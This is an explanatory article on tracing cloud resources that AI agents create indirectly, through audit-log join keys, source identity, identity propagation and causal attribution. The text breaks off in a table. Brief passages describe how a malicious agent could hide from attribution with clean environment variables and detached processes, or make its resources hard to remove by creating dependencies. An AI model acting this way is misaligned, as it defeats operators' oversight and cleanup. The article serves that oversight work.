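# Tracing the resources that an AI agent creates indirectly through automation

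## Why does the log name someone else as the creator?

Companies increasingly use AI agents to write and change software that runs in the cloud, on computers rented from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). A cloud resource is anything a customer can create in an account with such a provider, such as a storage bucket, a message queue, a small program, or a set of permissions. When an agent creates a resource itself, the provider's log lists the agent as the creator. An agent can also create resources indirectly. It writes some code, a person approves it, other software deploys it, and the deployed code runs on a timer and creates more resources, perhaps including more agents. Tracing these indirect resources means following the chain from the agent's own action to the resulting resource, which is difficult mainly because almost every log entry along the way lists a name other than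 the agent's.

### Agents, identities and automation

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), defines AI agents as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. Most current agents are a large language model with tools for running commands, editing files and calling other services. An agent session is one run of an agent on one task, and it usually has an identifier. GitHub, the code-hosting service, records that identifier in its audit log as `agent_session_id`, along with a field that marks the actor as an AI agent and another for the person who started it.

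A child agent is one that another agent starts, either directly or through code it wrote. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from five countries call this "spawning" sub-agents and warn that a system's operators can't always see the resulting chains of delegation.

A principal is the user, role, service account or agent identity that a system authenticates and names in its log. (Authenticating a caller means checking that it is who it claims to be, usually with a secret key.) *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any entity whose authority or accountability bears on an action, including the human who first asked for it. The narrow sense is more useful for reading logs, because the human who first asked often doesn't appear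 in them.

A service account is an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that whoever assumes a role receives a session with that role's permissions. This role session is unrelated to an agent session. It comes with a temporary credential, a key that stops working after a set time, often an hour. An audit log is a platform's record of who called which operation on which resource, and when. AWS's audit log is CloudTrail.

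The remaining terms describe automation that predates AI agents. A pipeline, or CI/CD pipeline (for "continuous integration and continuous delivery"), is a program that starts when code changes, tests the new code and puts it into service. Each execution is called a run. Infrastructure-as-code is a set of text files that declare which cloud resources should exist, and a tool creates the resources from those files. A serverless function is a small piece of code that the provider runs on demand, so the customer doesn't manage a server. A scheduled job is a timer that starts something at fixed times.

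### One branch, seven items

The following case is an invented one, though each step in it is ordinary.

A company asks an agent to add a daily data export to its application. In session S1, the agent writes the export code and infrastructure code that declares a function to run it, a role for the function and a schedule. It pushes both to the company's repository on a separate branch, b1. A person reads the branch and merges it into the main code. The merge triggers pipeline run R1, which takes on a role called Deploy and creates function F, F's role RF and daily schedule T. Session S1 has already ended by then.

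The next day, T fires. F runs as RF, creates a storage bucket B and starts a child agent, A2, to check the exported data. A2 creates a message queue Q under its own identity.

| Item | What it is | How it came to exist | Identity in the log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b1 | Branch of code | The agent pushed it in session S1 | The agent |
| F | Serverless function | Pipeline run R1 created it | Deploy |
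| RF | Role that F runs under | Pipeline run R1 created it | Deploy |
| T | Daily schedule | Pipeline run R1 created it | Deploy |
| B | Storage bucket | F created it | RF |
| A2 | Child agent | F started it | RF |
| Q | Message queue | A2 created it | A2 |

Someone who searches all the company's logs for the agent's identity finds b1 and nothing else. b1 is a direct resource: the log records its creation under the agent's own identity. The other six are transitive resources, which exist because of the agent's action but which another identity created further along the chain. (Whether the agent should answer for all six, given that a person approved the merge, is a separate question with tests of its own.)

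Each step in the chain is called a hop, and a hop where the acting principal changes is called an identity switch. The example has four identity switches, though one would have been enough to make the search fail: from the agent to the person who merges, from that person to Deploy, from Deploy to RF, and from RF to A2.

Searching for the other names doesn't solve this. The pipeline uses the Deploy role for everyone's code, so a search for Deploy returns F, RF and T mixed in with everything else that every team has shipped. A search for RF is more precise, but the investigator must already know that RF matters, and RF did not exist when the agent was working.

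### What an entry records

None of the entries in the table is wrong. It helps to go through the creation of F slowly.

R1 first asks AWS for permission to act as Deploy and receives a temporary credential. It then sends a request to create a function, signed with that credential. AWS checks the signature, finds that the key belongs to a session of Deploy, checks that Deploy may create functions, creates F and writes a log entry. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, the identity part of the entry describes the type of identity that made the request and the credentials it used. For F, it would show the type `AssumedRole`, the name Deploy, a name for the role session and the time at which AWS issued the credential. The entry also gives the time of the request, the network address it came from and the operation. The entry is accurate, but it doesn't mention b1, S1 or the person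 who merged. Those facts are in the records of the code host and the pipeline, and by default AWS didn't have them when it wrote the entry.

AWS's documentation has a table of what CloudTrail shows for each way of obtaining temporary credentials. For calls that follow an ordinary role assumption, the table lists "Role identity only (no user)". It lists the same for callers who prove their identity through an outside web login, as many pipelines do. The request to assume the role has its own log entry with information about the caller, so the evidence may still exist, but it is not in the entry about F. Administrators can also require callers to supply a "source identity", a label that stays attached to later calls in the role session, but they have to set this up beforehand.

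An audit log records the authenticated caller, but a resource's origin depends on its history, which in the example runs through a code host, a pipeline, a cloud account and an overnight wait. Surapani and colleagues point out that, for agents in general, the actor that chooses an action, the user who requested the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. For F, the agent chose the action, a person approved it, the pipeline held the credential and AWS received the request. AWS could authenticate only the pipeline, because the pipeline held the credential.

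The log should keep naming Deploy, the caller, as F's creator, because access control depends on the caller. If Deploy has far more permissions than it needs, the way to discover this is to look at what it actually does, and entries that named the agent would hide those actions. They would also make an agent with no right to create functions appear to have created one. The origin has to be recorded in addition to the caller.

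The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise giving each agent a distinct identity and the fewest permissions its tasks require. An agent set up this way may only be able to push branches. Only branches will then appear under its name, and it will create cloud resources only indirectly, through automation. A short list of direct resources is therefore weak evidence that an agent has had little effect, because the list may be short only because the agent's permissions were sensibly restricted.

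### Who needs the origin

An operator who wants to end an agent or reset it to a clean state has the most immediate need to trace what it created. Suppose the operator stops the agent, revokes its credentials and deletes b1. The merged code is still in the main branch, and F, RF and T are still in the cloud account. The next day T fires again, F runs again, and another child agent may start. If the operator deletes B and Q by hand, F can create replacements on its next run. The operator has to find and remove T, but a later pipeline run may restore it because the infrastructure code still declares it.

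An incident investigator usually starts with a suspicious resource and doesn't know who is behind it. AWS's *Analyze and understand IAM role usage with Amazon Detective* says that roles can make it "more complex to determine who performed an action". In its example, an alert reports that someone has switched off CloudTrail logging. The alert gives only the user type, `AssumedRole`, and the name of an administrator role, which don't identify a person. The investigator finds that the role session is named "sara", and that Sara used this role to assume a second one, then launched a virtual server under the second role.

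That investigation works because every step took place inside AWS and the session name contained the user's name, a convention that people don't always follow. Starting from bucket B would be harder. B's log entry leads to RF, and the entry for RF's creation leads to Deploy. Deploy's session name might well identify the pipeline rather than the agent, and the investigator would then have to continue the search outside AWS.

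An auditor needs to know who authorised Q, but Q's log entry names A2, which is software that other software started. Q exists because one person gave the agent its task and another merged the branch, yet the cloud log entries for Q name neither of them. The US standards agency was treating this as an open problem in February 2026, when Booth and colleagues sought outside advice on questions including how to bind agent actions back to human authorisation. They proposed deployment pipelines that use AI agents as a possible case to study.

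### How many organisations can do it

The best available estimate is that 28% of organisations can reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system across all environments". It comes from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit, which collected 285 online responses from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. In the same survey, 84% doubted that they could pass a compliance audit focused on agent behaviour or access controls.

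Strata Identity, which sells software for managing the identities of people and agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance's analysts interpreted the results, but Strata gains if companies believe they have a problem. The answers are also people's opinions of their own organisations, not results from a test of whether they could trace a storage bucket to its source.

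Strata describes the 28% as those who can trace actions back to "a human sponsor", which is a stricter test than the Alliance's wording, "a human or system". Under the Alliance's wording, a company that could trace F back only as far as Deploy might reasonably have answered yes, because Deploy belongs to a system. The share that could trace Q back to S1 is therefore probably below 28%, at least as of late 2025. Many respondents also had limited experience with agents. The full report, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), says that 40% of organisations had agents in production and another 31% were running pilots or tests. Only 21% kept a real-time inventory of their agents, and a company without a good inventory may not know which identity to start searching from.

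Some of the tooling has improved since. GitHub's March 2026 announcement, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, describes a link that GitHub now adds to every commit (a saved set of code changes) by its Copilot coding agent. The link leads to the full log of the session that produced the commit. The commit also names Copilot as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, so b1 is easy to attribute on a platform like that.

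In other setups, the log may name someone else as the creator of even b1. Strata also reports that teams share human credentials and access tokens with their agents, and an agent that pushes a branch with a developer's token appears in the log as the developer. This seems to be common, or at least confusion about it does. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations in a different survey, commissioned by the security company Aembit, could not clearly distinguish human activity from agent activity. If the agent in the example had used a developer's token, a search for the agent's identity would have missed all seven items.

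## When does a resource count as the agent's if the agent did not create it?

Function F created bucket B, run R1 created F, and R1 started because a person merged the agent's branch. This chain contains several kinds of causal connection, and they don't all lead to the same conclusion about whose bucket it is.

### Trigger, definition and delegation links

A trigger link joins an event to the run it started. The merge started R1, so a trigger link joins them. A definition link joins a change in code or configuration to whatever later comes from it. The infrastructure code on b1 declares F, so a definition link runs from b1 to F. A delegation link joins a principal, such as RF, to the agent it authorised to act, such as A2.

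An identity switch can coincide with any of these kinds of link and is not a separate kind. The trigger link between the merge and R1 is also an identity switch, because the merge appears under a person's name and R1 appears under Deploy.

Trigger and definition links often lead to different parties. Suppose an operator deletes F by hand, and a developer on another team then merges an unrelated fix. The pipeline runs, finds F declared but missing, and creates it again. The trigger link for the new F leads to the developer, who may never have heard of F, while the definition link still leads to the agent.

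*PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the web standards body W3C, offers a general vocabulary for such histories. It has entities (things), activities (events that take time) and agents, linked by relations that point backwards in time. A PROV agent is anything that bears some responsibility, so a person, a company or the Deploy role could be one.

| Link | Edge in the example | Nearest PROV relations |
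| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | The merge started R1 | R1 `wasInformedBy` the merge |
| Definition | Code from b1 declares F | R1 `used` the code; F `wasGeneratedBy` R1 |
| Delegation | RF authorised A2 | A2 `actedOnBehalfOf` RF |
| Identity switch | The merge is under a person's name, R1 under Deploy | No single relation; each activity `wasAssociatedWith` a different agent |

PROV's `wasInformedBy` fits only some of these links. It means that one activity used something another activity generated, which is true of R1 and the merged code. But schedule T can start F without passing it any data. PROV has a separate relation for this, `wasStartedBy`, which can also name the activity that generated the trigger. Since R1 created T, that relation can connect the next day's run of F to R1. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in language-model agents, keeps PROV's meanings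 for using, generating and deriving, but gives triggering and dependence stronger meanings than PROV does.

A path of these relations doesn't prove influence. Suppose R1 also created a database that another team had declared. R1 used the agent's code and generated the database, but the code didn't influence the database. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting isn't derived from that paint. PROV has a relation for derivation, `wasDerivedFrom`, but W3C deliberately doesn't specify when it holds.

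Longer paths add a further problem, because `wasInformedBy` is not transitive. Suppose a service writes a file at 9:00 and a job reads it at once. At 10:00 the agent changes the service's settings. The agent's change informed the service and the service informed the job, but the agent's change did not inform the job, which had finished before the agent did anything. W3C's companion document on constraints gives a similar counterexample.

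Cheney (2010), in *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance*, compared provenance graphs with formal theories of causation and similarly concluded that following every edge to find everything reachable is a safe over-approximation, but may be very inaccurate. It is safe only if the graph has all its edges, which is a large assumption for cloud logs. The links therefore give a list of candidates, and we need another criterion to decide which of them count as the agent's.

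### Would it exist if the agent had not acted?

The obvious candidate is the but-for test that lawyers use, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. By this test, a cloud resource counts as the agent's if it would not exist had the agent not acted. If the agent had not pushed b1, there would have been nothing to merge, so R1 would not have created F, RF or T. B, A2 and Q would not exist without F. All six transitive resources therefore depend on the agent. The other team's database doesn't, because a later pipeline run would have created it anyway.

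The agent can still count as a cause of F even if the company wanted a data export and a developer would otherwise have written one, creating something very like F. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows us to hold other facts at their actual values when we imagine the agent not acting. No developer in fact wrote the export, so if we hold that fixed and remove the agent's work, F does not exist.

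For declared resources, an investigator can run the test fairly easily by removing the agent's lines from the code and checking whether anything still declares F. An agent's own choices are harder to test, because a language model may choose differently on each run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that resamples one step of an agent's run and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. An investigator could use a similar tool to test whether an instruction in F's code made A2 create Q, or whether A2 would usually have created a queue anyway.

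An agent can also affect when a resource appears or how it is configured without causing it to exist. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl discuss a forest that gets heavy rain in April and lightning in both May and June. It burns in June, but without the rain it would have burned in May. On their account, the rain did not cause the fire, but it did cause the fire to happen in June rather than May. In the same way, an agent can cause a resource to appear on Monday instead of Tuesday. An agent that makes an existing private bucket public has caused the change in access but not the bucket's existence.

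### Hard cases

When a person approves the merge, F depends on both the approval and the agent's code. In Halpern and Pearl's example, two arsonists' matches are both needed to burn down a forest, and each arsonist is a cause of the fire. Likewise, F's history includes both the agent and the approver.

Suppose a backup job is due at 2 a.m. and the agent starts it at 1 a.m. If the job makes only one backup a day and skips the 2 a.m. run, a backup would have existed anyway, and the agent changed only its timing and perhaps its contents. If every run makes a new backup, the 1 a.m. run adds one that would not exist without the agent. The agent triggered the job in both cases, so the investigator needs to know how the job behaves to tell them apart.

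An agent might edit a module (a reusable block of infrastructure code) that ten services share. If the edit makes the services keep their logs for longer, it changes the configuration of ten existing services. If it adds a queue to the module, it creates ten new queues. Some edits are harder to classify because the infrastructure tool can't apply them in place, so it deletes the old resource and creates a replacement. The replacement looks new because its creation entry is dated after the agent's commit, but it does the same job as the old resource. For most purposes, it's better to treat this as a configuration change.

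Two agents' commits may also ship in one deployment. For example, the first commit may declare a queue and the second a database table. Trigger links lead from both commits to both resources, which PROV allows because several activities may start the same activity. Definition links connect each resource only to the commit that declares it, so the queue is linked to the first commit and not the second, without which it would still exist.

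Autoscalers, which add machines to a service as its load rises, make it harder to decide what to count as a cause. If an agent deploys a new service and many customers arrive, the extra machines depend on both the deployment and the customers. Halpern and Pearl let whoever builds the causal model decide which facts are candidate causes and which are background, like the oxygen in a forest fire. Someone cleaning up after the agent can treat the traffic as background, but someone explaining a large bill probably can't. If the agent only replaced an older version of the service, that version would have needed extra machines too, so only the difference in the number of machines is due to the agent.

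### When either cause would have been enough

The but-for test breaks down in a variant of the shared deployment. Two agents each add a feature that needs a log bucket, L, and the infrastructure code creates L if at least one feature asks for it. One run deploys both commits and creates L. Write C1 and C2 for the two commits, with value 1 if the commit happened and 0 if not. Then

L = C1 or C2, with C1 = C2 = 1.

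If only C1 is set to 0, L is still 1, and the same is true if only C2 is set to 0. By the but-for test, neither agent caused L, even though L would not exist if both had done nothing.

Halpern and Pearl solve this by running the test under a contingency, an imagined change to some other part of the situation. If C2 had been 0, L would depend entirely on C1, so the first commit is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the second. The imagined change must not interfere with the process that actually produced the outcome, or almost anything could become a cause.

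Halpern's 2015 revision is stricter. It lets us hold other facts at their actual values but not change them, and C2 was actually 1. L disappears only if both commits are changed, so the two commits together are the cause and each is part of it. In practice, both agents stay in L's history under either version. But the revision distinguishes "both were needed" from "either was enough", and anyone deciding whether to delete L needs to know which applies.

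Now suppose the commits ship separately. The first agent's run creates L at 10:00, and the second agent's run finds L already there at 10:20. The second commit would have created L if the first had not. In Halpern and Pearl's version of this case, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, so her throw is the cause and Billy's is not. They say that a model must include a variable that differs according to which throw broke the bottle to get this result. For L, the creation entry in the audit log can supply that variable if it identifies the run and not only the Deploy role that both runs share.

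Causation on this account is not transitive either. Suppose an agent deletes a bucket, and a reconciler (a program that keeps making a running system match a declared configuration) puts it back before noon. The deletion caused the reconciler to act, and the reconciler's action caused a bucket of that name to exist at noon. But the deletion did not cause a bucket of that name to exist at noon, because one would have existed then without the deletion.

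This theory is useful but not settled. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls the Halpern–Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but compares twelve formal definitions and argues for a rival. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is right, and thinks the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, also accept that the choice of variables makes judgments of actual causation subjective. It therefore seems better to ask what the list of resources is for than to look for one correct list.

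### Where to stop, by purpose

A removal list must not include things that others rely on. A sensible rule is to list a resource only if its existence depends on the agent, and to stop at anything that someone outside the agent's chain now uses. If the finance team has built a dashboard on B, then B stays and gets a new owner. Where the agent only changed a configuration, as with the ten services, the operator reverts the change and deletes nothing. The but-for test's odd result for L is correct here, because L would exist without the first agent and the second agent's feature needs it. Cleaning up after the first agent should therefore leave L alone.

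The objection to this rule is that it leaves dangerous resources running. An agent could make a resource hard to remove simply by getting other services to use it, and a person would then have to decide whether the danger outweighs the disruption of removing it. Reliance is also difficult to see, because a job that runs once a year leaves no trace for months. Switching a resource off for a while before deleting it helps reveal whether anything relies on it.

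An incident investigation should instead err towards including too much, since a missed resource can leave an attacker or a faulty agent with a foothold. Investigators should follow every link, including effects on timing and configuration, and stop only where evidence shows that the agent's action could not have had an effect, as with the job that finished before 10:00. They should keep a resource in if its link to the agent is uncertain. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, propose a "blast radius" query that is broader in one respect, because it returns every resource that an agent read, wrote, shared or invoked under a given delegation. A companion query covers the delegations that descend from that delegation. Both queries need a record of who authorised what, which Mishra and Sharad prove cannot in general be recovered from causal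 traces alone.

On a shared pipeline, this rule can soon cover most of the company, which is Cheney's over-approximation in practice. Investigators can't tell where to look from a scope that large, but they can keep the wide list and work through it in order, starting with resources whose existence depends on the agent, then those it reconfigured, then those where it changed only the timing.

Responsibility also depends on who gave approval. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes responsibility as a chain from user to agent to tool to service, possibly with a human approval along the way. A workable rule is to trace back from the resource to the first person who had the authority to refuse and enough information to judge. For F, that is whoever merged the branch. For Q, it is the same person if the merged code showed that A2 could create queues, and otherwise whoever gave the agent its task.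 Chockler and Halpern's formal theory in *Responsibility and Blame* also makes the degree of blame depend on what people knew, and treats blame separately from causation.

This rule can make the reviewer a scapegoat. Someone who approves a thousand lines of generated code on a busy afternoon has authority and, nominally, information, while the manager who set the task and the deadline escapes blame. In W3C's PROV model, whoever delegates work retains some responsibility for it, but the model doesn't specify how much. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, proposes recording, for each action, who requested it, which agent planned it, which agent executed it, which tool was used, and what authority and constraints applied. Such a record wouldn't divide the blame for Q, but it would identify the person who set the task as well as the person who clicked "approve".

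## What do cloud logs record when one identity takes on another?

The log entry for function F lists the creator as Deploy, a role that every team's pipeline runs share. But the entry usually also contains the identifier of the temporary credential that run R1 used, and AWS recorded the same identifier when it issued that credential. Anyone who can find both entries can trace Deploy back to whoever asked to act as Deploy. A value that appears in two records and shows that they belong to one chain is called a join key.

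### From a role back to its caller

A program that already has an AWS identity takes on a role by calling `AssumeRole`, an operation in the Security Token Service (STS), the part of AWS that issues temporary credentials. The role can be in a different AWS account, which is a separate container for resources with its own log. Companies often keep their build tools in one account and their live systems in another. AWS publishes sample log entries for a user, John, who takes on a role called EC2-dev in a different account. CloudTrail writes an entry for the request in each account. When John then uses the role, such as to create a bucket, CloudTrail writes an entry for that too.

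| Field | `AssumeRole` entry in John's account | `AssumeRole` entry in the role's account | Entry for the new bucket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity type | `IAMUser` | `AWSAccount` | `AssumedRole` |
| Caller | John, by name | John's account number and an internal ID | The role EC2-dev |
| Session name | `John-EC2-dev` | `John-EC2-dev` | `John-EC2-dev` |
| Temporary key ID | In the response | In the response, same value | In `accessKeyId`, same value |
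| `sharedEventID` | Present | Present, same value | Absent |

The caller's details are in the `userIdentity` block of the bucket's entry. There, `sessionIssuer` describes the role, `principalId` is an internal ID for the role followed by the session name, and `accessKeyId` identifies the credential that signed the request. John's name appears only in labels he supplied when he asked for the role: the session name and a source identity, which the account's administrator requires to match his user name.

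The key ID is a better link, because AWS generates it and the caller can't choose it. It is not secret (the secret key is a separate part of the credential), so AWS can safely log it. CloudTrail normally removes the response from entries for read-only calls. It classes `AssumeRole` as read-only but still keeps the whole response except the secret key. Otherwise, the key ID in the bucket's entry couldn't be matched to the `AssumeRole` entry.

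Suppose that R1 obtained Deploy through `AssumeRole`. To trace F, an investigator takes the `accessKeyId` from F's creation entry and searches for the `AssumeRole` entry with the same ID in its response. The `userIdentity` of that entry describes whoever asked for Deploy. If this caller was itself using a role, its own `accessKeyId` leads to an earlier `AssumeRole` entry, and the investigator repeats the search. The search ends at an identity that didn't come from another role, such as a permanent user, an AWS service or an outside login. (For an outside login, such as a pipeline's token from the code host, the entry describes the token's owner.)

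Knowing when AWS issued the credential makes the search much quicker. In another AWS sample, John uses the role JohnRole1 to take on JohnRole2 at 22:12:29. The entry shows that AWS issued the JohnRole1 credential at 21:50:54, so the investigator can go straight to the `AssumeRole` entries from that second.

Using one role to take on another is called role chaining. The log entry for each step contains the old key ID in `userIdentity` and the new one in the response. An investigator can therefore also search forwards from one credential by collecting every key obtained with it, then every key obtained with those, and listing what each one created.

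AWS warns that `accessKeyId` may be missing or blank for security reasons. When it is, the join fails, and the investigator has to use the role, the session name and the time of issue instead. These usually identify a single session, but not if a pipeline gives every run the same session name and two runs start in the same second. For sessions that began with certain kinds of sign-in, CloudTrail also records a `signInSessionArn`, which identifies the session more precisely than the role and session name do.

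### Across two accounts

The two `AssumeRole` entries describe the same request, but only the one in John's account identifies him as the caller. The other identifies the caller by an account number and an internal ID, and John's name appears only in the labels he supplied. Both entries have the same `sharedEventID`, so a company that owns both accounts and collects both logs can trace the bucket to John. If another company owns John's account, investigators have only the account number and any labels he supplied until that company shares its logs.

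*Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes a case of this from October 2026, in which an attacker used credentials from an AWS account associated with Qubole, a data-platform company. Qubole's customers had created roles that trusted this account. The attacker took on those roles and listed resources, gathered secrets and read stored data in several customers' accounts. A customer who traced the key ID from one of those calls would have reached Qubole's account, as they would for Qubole's legitimate work. Evidence of who was using the credentials inside that account would be in Qubole's records.

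Failed attempts are even harder for customers to see. If AWS denies a request to take on a role in another account, CloudTrail doesn't log the denial in the account that owns the role. An outsider could try many of a company's roles, and the company's log would contain only the attempts that worked.

AWS's newer arrangement for vendors, temporary delegated access, is easier to audit. When a vendor makes a call through it, the log entry includes the vendor's account number in a field called `invokedByDelegate`. The customer doesn't need a join to see that a vendor made the call, but the field doesn't identify a person or agent at the vendor.

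### A label that persists between roles

Searching by key ID becomes tedious when a chain has many hops, and it fails if an entry is missing. In April 2021, AWS introduced source identity, the label that stays attached to a caller's later calls. AWS (2021) said that customers would no longer have to piece together several entries, possibly from several accounts, to find out who had acted, though it promised the label only for "most actions".

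The source identity's main advantage over a session name is that it can't change. When John moves from JohnRole1 to JohnRole2 in AWS's sample, the session name changes to `Role2WithTags`, but the source identity is still `John`. If he asks for the second role with a different source identity, AWS denies the request. Session tags, which are named values such as a department or cost centre, also pass from role to role, but only if the caller marks them as transitive.

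Setting the label requires the `sts:SetSourceIdentity` permission. For role chaining and any switch between accounts, AWS requires this permission in both the caller's permissions policy, which lists what the caller may do, and the target role's trust policy, which lists who may take on the role. If either policy lacks it, the caller can't take on the role.

This makes source identity awkward to introduce in a company that already has hundreds of roles. Once the company's sign-in provider starts sending the label, every connected role whose trust policy lacks the permission stops working for people who sign in that way. AWS suggests setting up a separate provider that sends the label, then connecting roles to it as the company updates their policies. People also can't use AWS's web console to switch to a role that requires a source identity.

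AWS doesn't control what the source identity label contains. The label identifies the original user, as AWS's documentation says it does, only if the company's policies ensure it. This is easy for a human user, because a policy can require the label to match the person's sign-in name. But a pipeline's correct label changes with every run. A policy can require a label and restrict its format, but it can't check that session S1 wrote the code that R1 is deploying. Putting the label inside a signed token from an identity provider prevents the program requesting the role from making one up, though the provider still has to supply the correct label.

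The label can be 2 to 64 characters long, so it can hold a 36-character session identifier or a 40-character commit hash, but not both. The commit hash is probably the better choice where the code host already links commits to sessions, as GitHub does for its Copilot agent.

If the company does all this and R1 supplies S1's identifier as the source identity when it takes on Deploy, the entries for F, RF and T contain the identifier, so one search finds three of the six transitive resources. It doesn't find B, A2 or Q. When T fires the next day, AWS's function service starts a new session of RF without using Deploy's credential, so there is no role chain and the source identity doesn't carry over.

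CloudTrail also omits the source identity when an AWS service acts on behalf of a signed-in employee, whether the service uses its own identity or a service-linked role (a role that AWS predefines for one of its services). The entry may still include `invokedBy`, which names the service that made the request, and `inScopeOf`, which can identify the function or other resource involved. An investigator can use these fields to trace B to F, but not F to S1.

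### The user behind the role

AWS also has a feature called trusted identity propagation, which passes a user's verified identity along with the request. It began as a solution for applications that serve many employees through one role, because the log would otherwise record everything the employees do under that role. The application gets proof of the user's identity from IAM Identity Center, AWS's sign-in service for a company's staff, and presents that proof when requesting the role session.

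An older version of the proof was used only for logging. According to AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions*, a single version is now used both for logging and for deciding what the user may do. Identity-enhanced sessions can now be used to call any AWS service (AWS, 2024). Services that use version 1.09 or later of CloudTrail's event format record the user's ID in a field called `onBehalfOf`. For example, AWS's *Monitoring and auditing with CloudTrail* (2026) tells administrators of SageMaker AI, AWS's machine-learning service, to check this field to find out who performed an action.

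In that form, the feature was of little use for tracing agents because the `onBehalfOf` field contained only a user ID and the directory it came from. A company could tell which employee a request was made for, but it had nowhere to record that an agent was doing the work, or in which session.

In November 2026, AWS extended trusted identity propagation to outside identity providers that use OpenID Connect, a standard for signed tokens containing statements about a user. A company can run such a provider itself and decide what statements the tokens contain. CloudTrail now records the user in `onBehalfOf` and can include further statements from the provider in a new field, `transactionContext`. AWS's announcement, *Know the identity behind the role*, uses a deployment pipeline and a risk score as examples.

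Source identity is a single string, whereas `transactionContext` can hold several named values. A pipeline's token could in principle include the commit, the run and the agent session separately, which would avoid the 64-character limit on source identity.

### An agent's name in CloudTrail

Within about a week of the launch, Steele (2026) used it to put an agent's name and session into CloudTrail, as described in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*. The demonstration uses agents that run on an engineer's laptop with the engineer's own AWS access, so their work normally looks exactly like the engineer's in the logs.

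When a command on the laptop needs AWS credentials, a small program checks environment variables to see whether an agent started the command. Environment variables are named values that a program inherits from whatever launched it. Claude Code sets one called `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`, Codex sets `CODEX_THREAD_ID`, and Amp sets `AMP_THREAD_ID`. The small program passes what it finds to an identity provider that Steele built, which issues a token containing those details. AWS accepts the token, issues a credential for a role, and copies the details into the log entries for calls made with that credential.

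In the sample entry, the session issuer is the role `agent-creds-demo` and the subject of `onBehalfOf` is `aidan`. Its `transactionContext` lists, in order, the agent (`amp`), the identifier of the agent's session, the laptop's serial number and the kind of evidence for the agent's presence (`env`). A single entry therefore connects the role, the person, the agent and the session without a join.

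An agent with control of the laptop could lie to the identity provider. Steele's partial answer is App Attest, a feature of Apple's macOS 27 that lets a provider verify that a request came from an unmodified copy of a particular program. In the demonstration, the private key that identifies the laptop is also in protected hardware, where only the signed program can use it.

These protections establish which program sent the report, but that program can still be wrong about what started it. Steele describes the detection as best-effort and explains that a malicious agent could evade it by launching the command with clean environment variables and detaching it from the process that started it. CloudTrail would then contain an ordinary entry for Aidan. A person could also make their own work look like an agent's by setting one of the variables by hand, although few would have a reason to. An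 agent's name in the entry is therefore fairly good evidence that the agent was involved, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that a human acted alone. Steele intends the tool for day-to-day operations, not as a security barrier, and says that an AI wrote the code, which Steele hasn't reviewed closely.

The demonstration also covers only direct calls. The operation in the sample entry is `GetCallerIdentity`, which returns the caller's identity and creates nothing. Steele doesn't take on a second role, so the demonstration doesn't show whether `transactionContext` persists through role chaining as source identity does. In the example of the seven items, the agent never calls AWS during session S1 and only pushes b1 to the code host. Steele's program would therefore add nothing to F's entry unless the pipeline also obtained a token containing S1's identifier.

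AWS is also developing separate identities for agents. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* describes a preview, announced on 1 December 2026, that gives every agent and sub-agent its own credentials. KBY couldn't yet say how these would relate to existing roles. A few days later, 林 (2026) reported in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* that AWS compares a program's actual environment with a template and then issues a short-lived credential through STS. Separate credentials should make it easier to tell one agent's calls from another's, but a child agent's name doesn't by itself show who started it.

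### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud makes the most common identity switch easier to trace than AWS does by default. A program on Google Cloud can "impersonate" a service account, which is roughly equivalent to taking on an AWS role. The audit log entry for its next call has the service account in `principalEmail` and the identities behind it in `serviceAccountDelegationInfo`, listed in the order they delegated. If a pipeline impersonated a Deploy service account to create F, F's creation entry would contain both identities. On AWS, an investigator would need two entries and a key ID to find both.

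The list covers only the chain of impersonation behind that call, so it would include the pipeline's identity but not the agent session that wrote the code. When F runs the next day under its own service account, the list starts again and would contain, at most, one of Google's internal service identities.

In Azure, by contrast, programs usually sign in under one identity and keep it. The identity may be a service principal, which is an account for software, or a managed identity, which is a service principal whose credentials Azure manages. The `caller` field in Azure's activity log contains an email address or similar name for a person and an identifier for a program. For F, this field would identify the pipeline, and no field would correspond to AWS's session issuer, because the pipeline didn't take on a role.

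Each event in the activity log also has a `correlationId`, which it shares with other events in the same larger operation. If R1 created F and F's identity and schedule in one template deployment, the three creation events would have the same `correlationId`, so an investigator who had found F could use it to find the identity and the schedule. It wouldn't help them find the commit, and F's later runs would have new values.

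The table compares these fields when one role takes on another, when the second role is in a different account, and when a service starts a new session, as AWS Lambda does with RF.

| Field | One role takes on another | The role is in another account | A service starts a new session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS session name | Replaced by a new name | In both accounts' `AssumeRole` entries | Replaced by a new name |
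| AWS temporary key ID | Replaced, but the `AssumeRole` entry has the old and new IDs | New ID is in both accounts' entries | Leads back only to the service |
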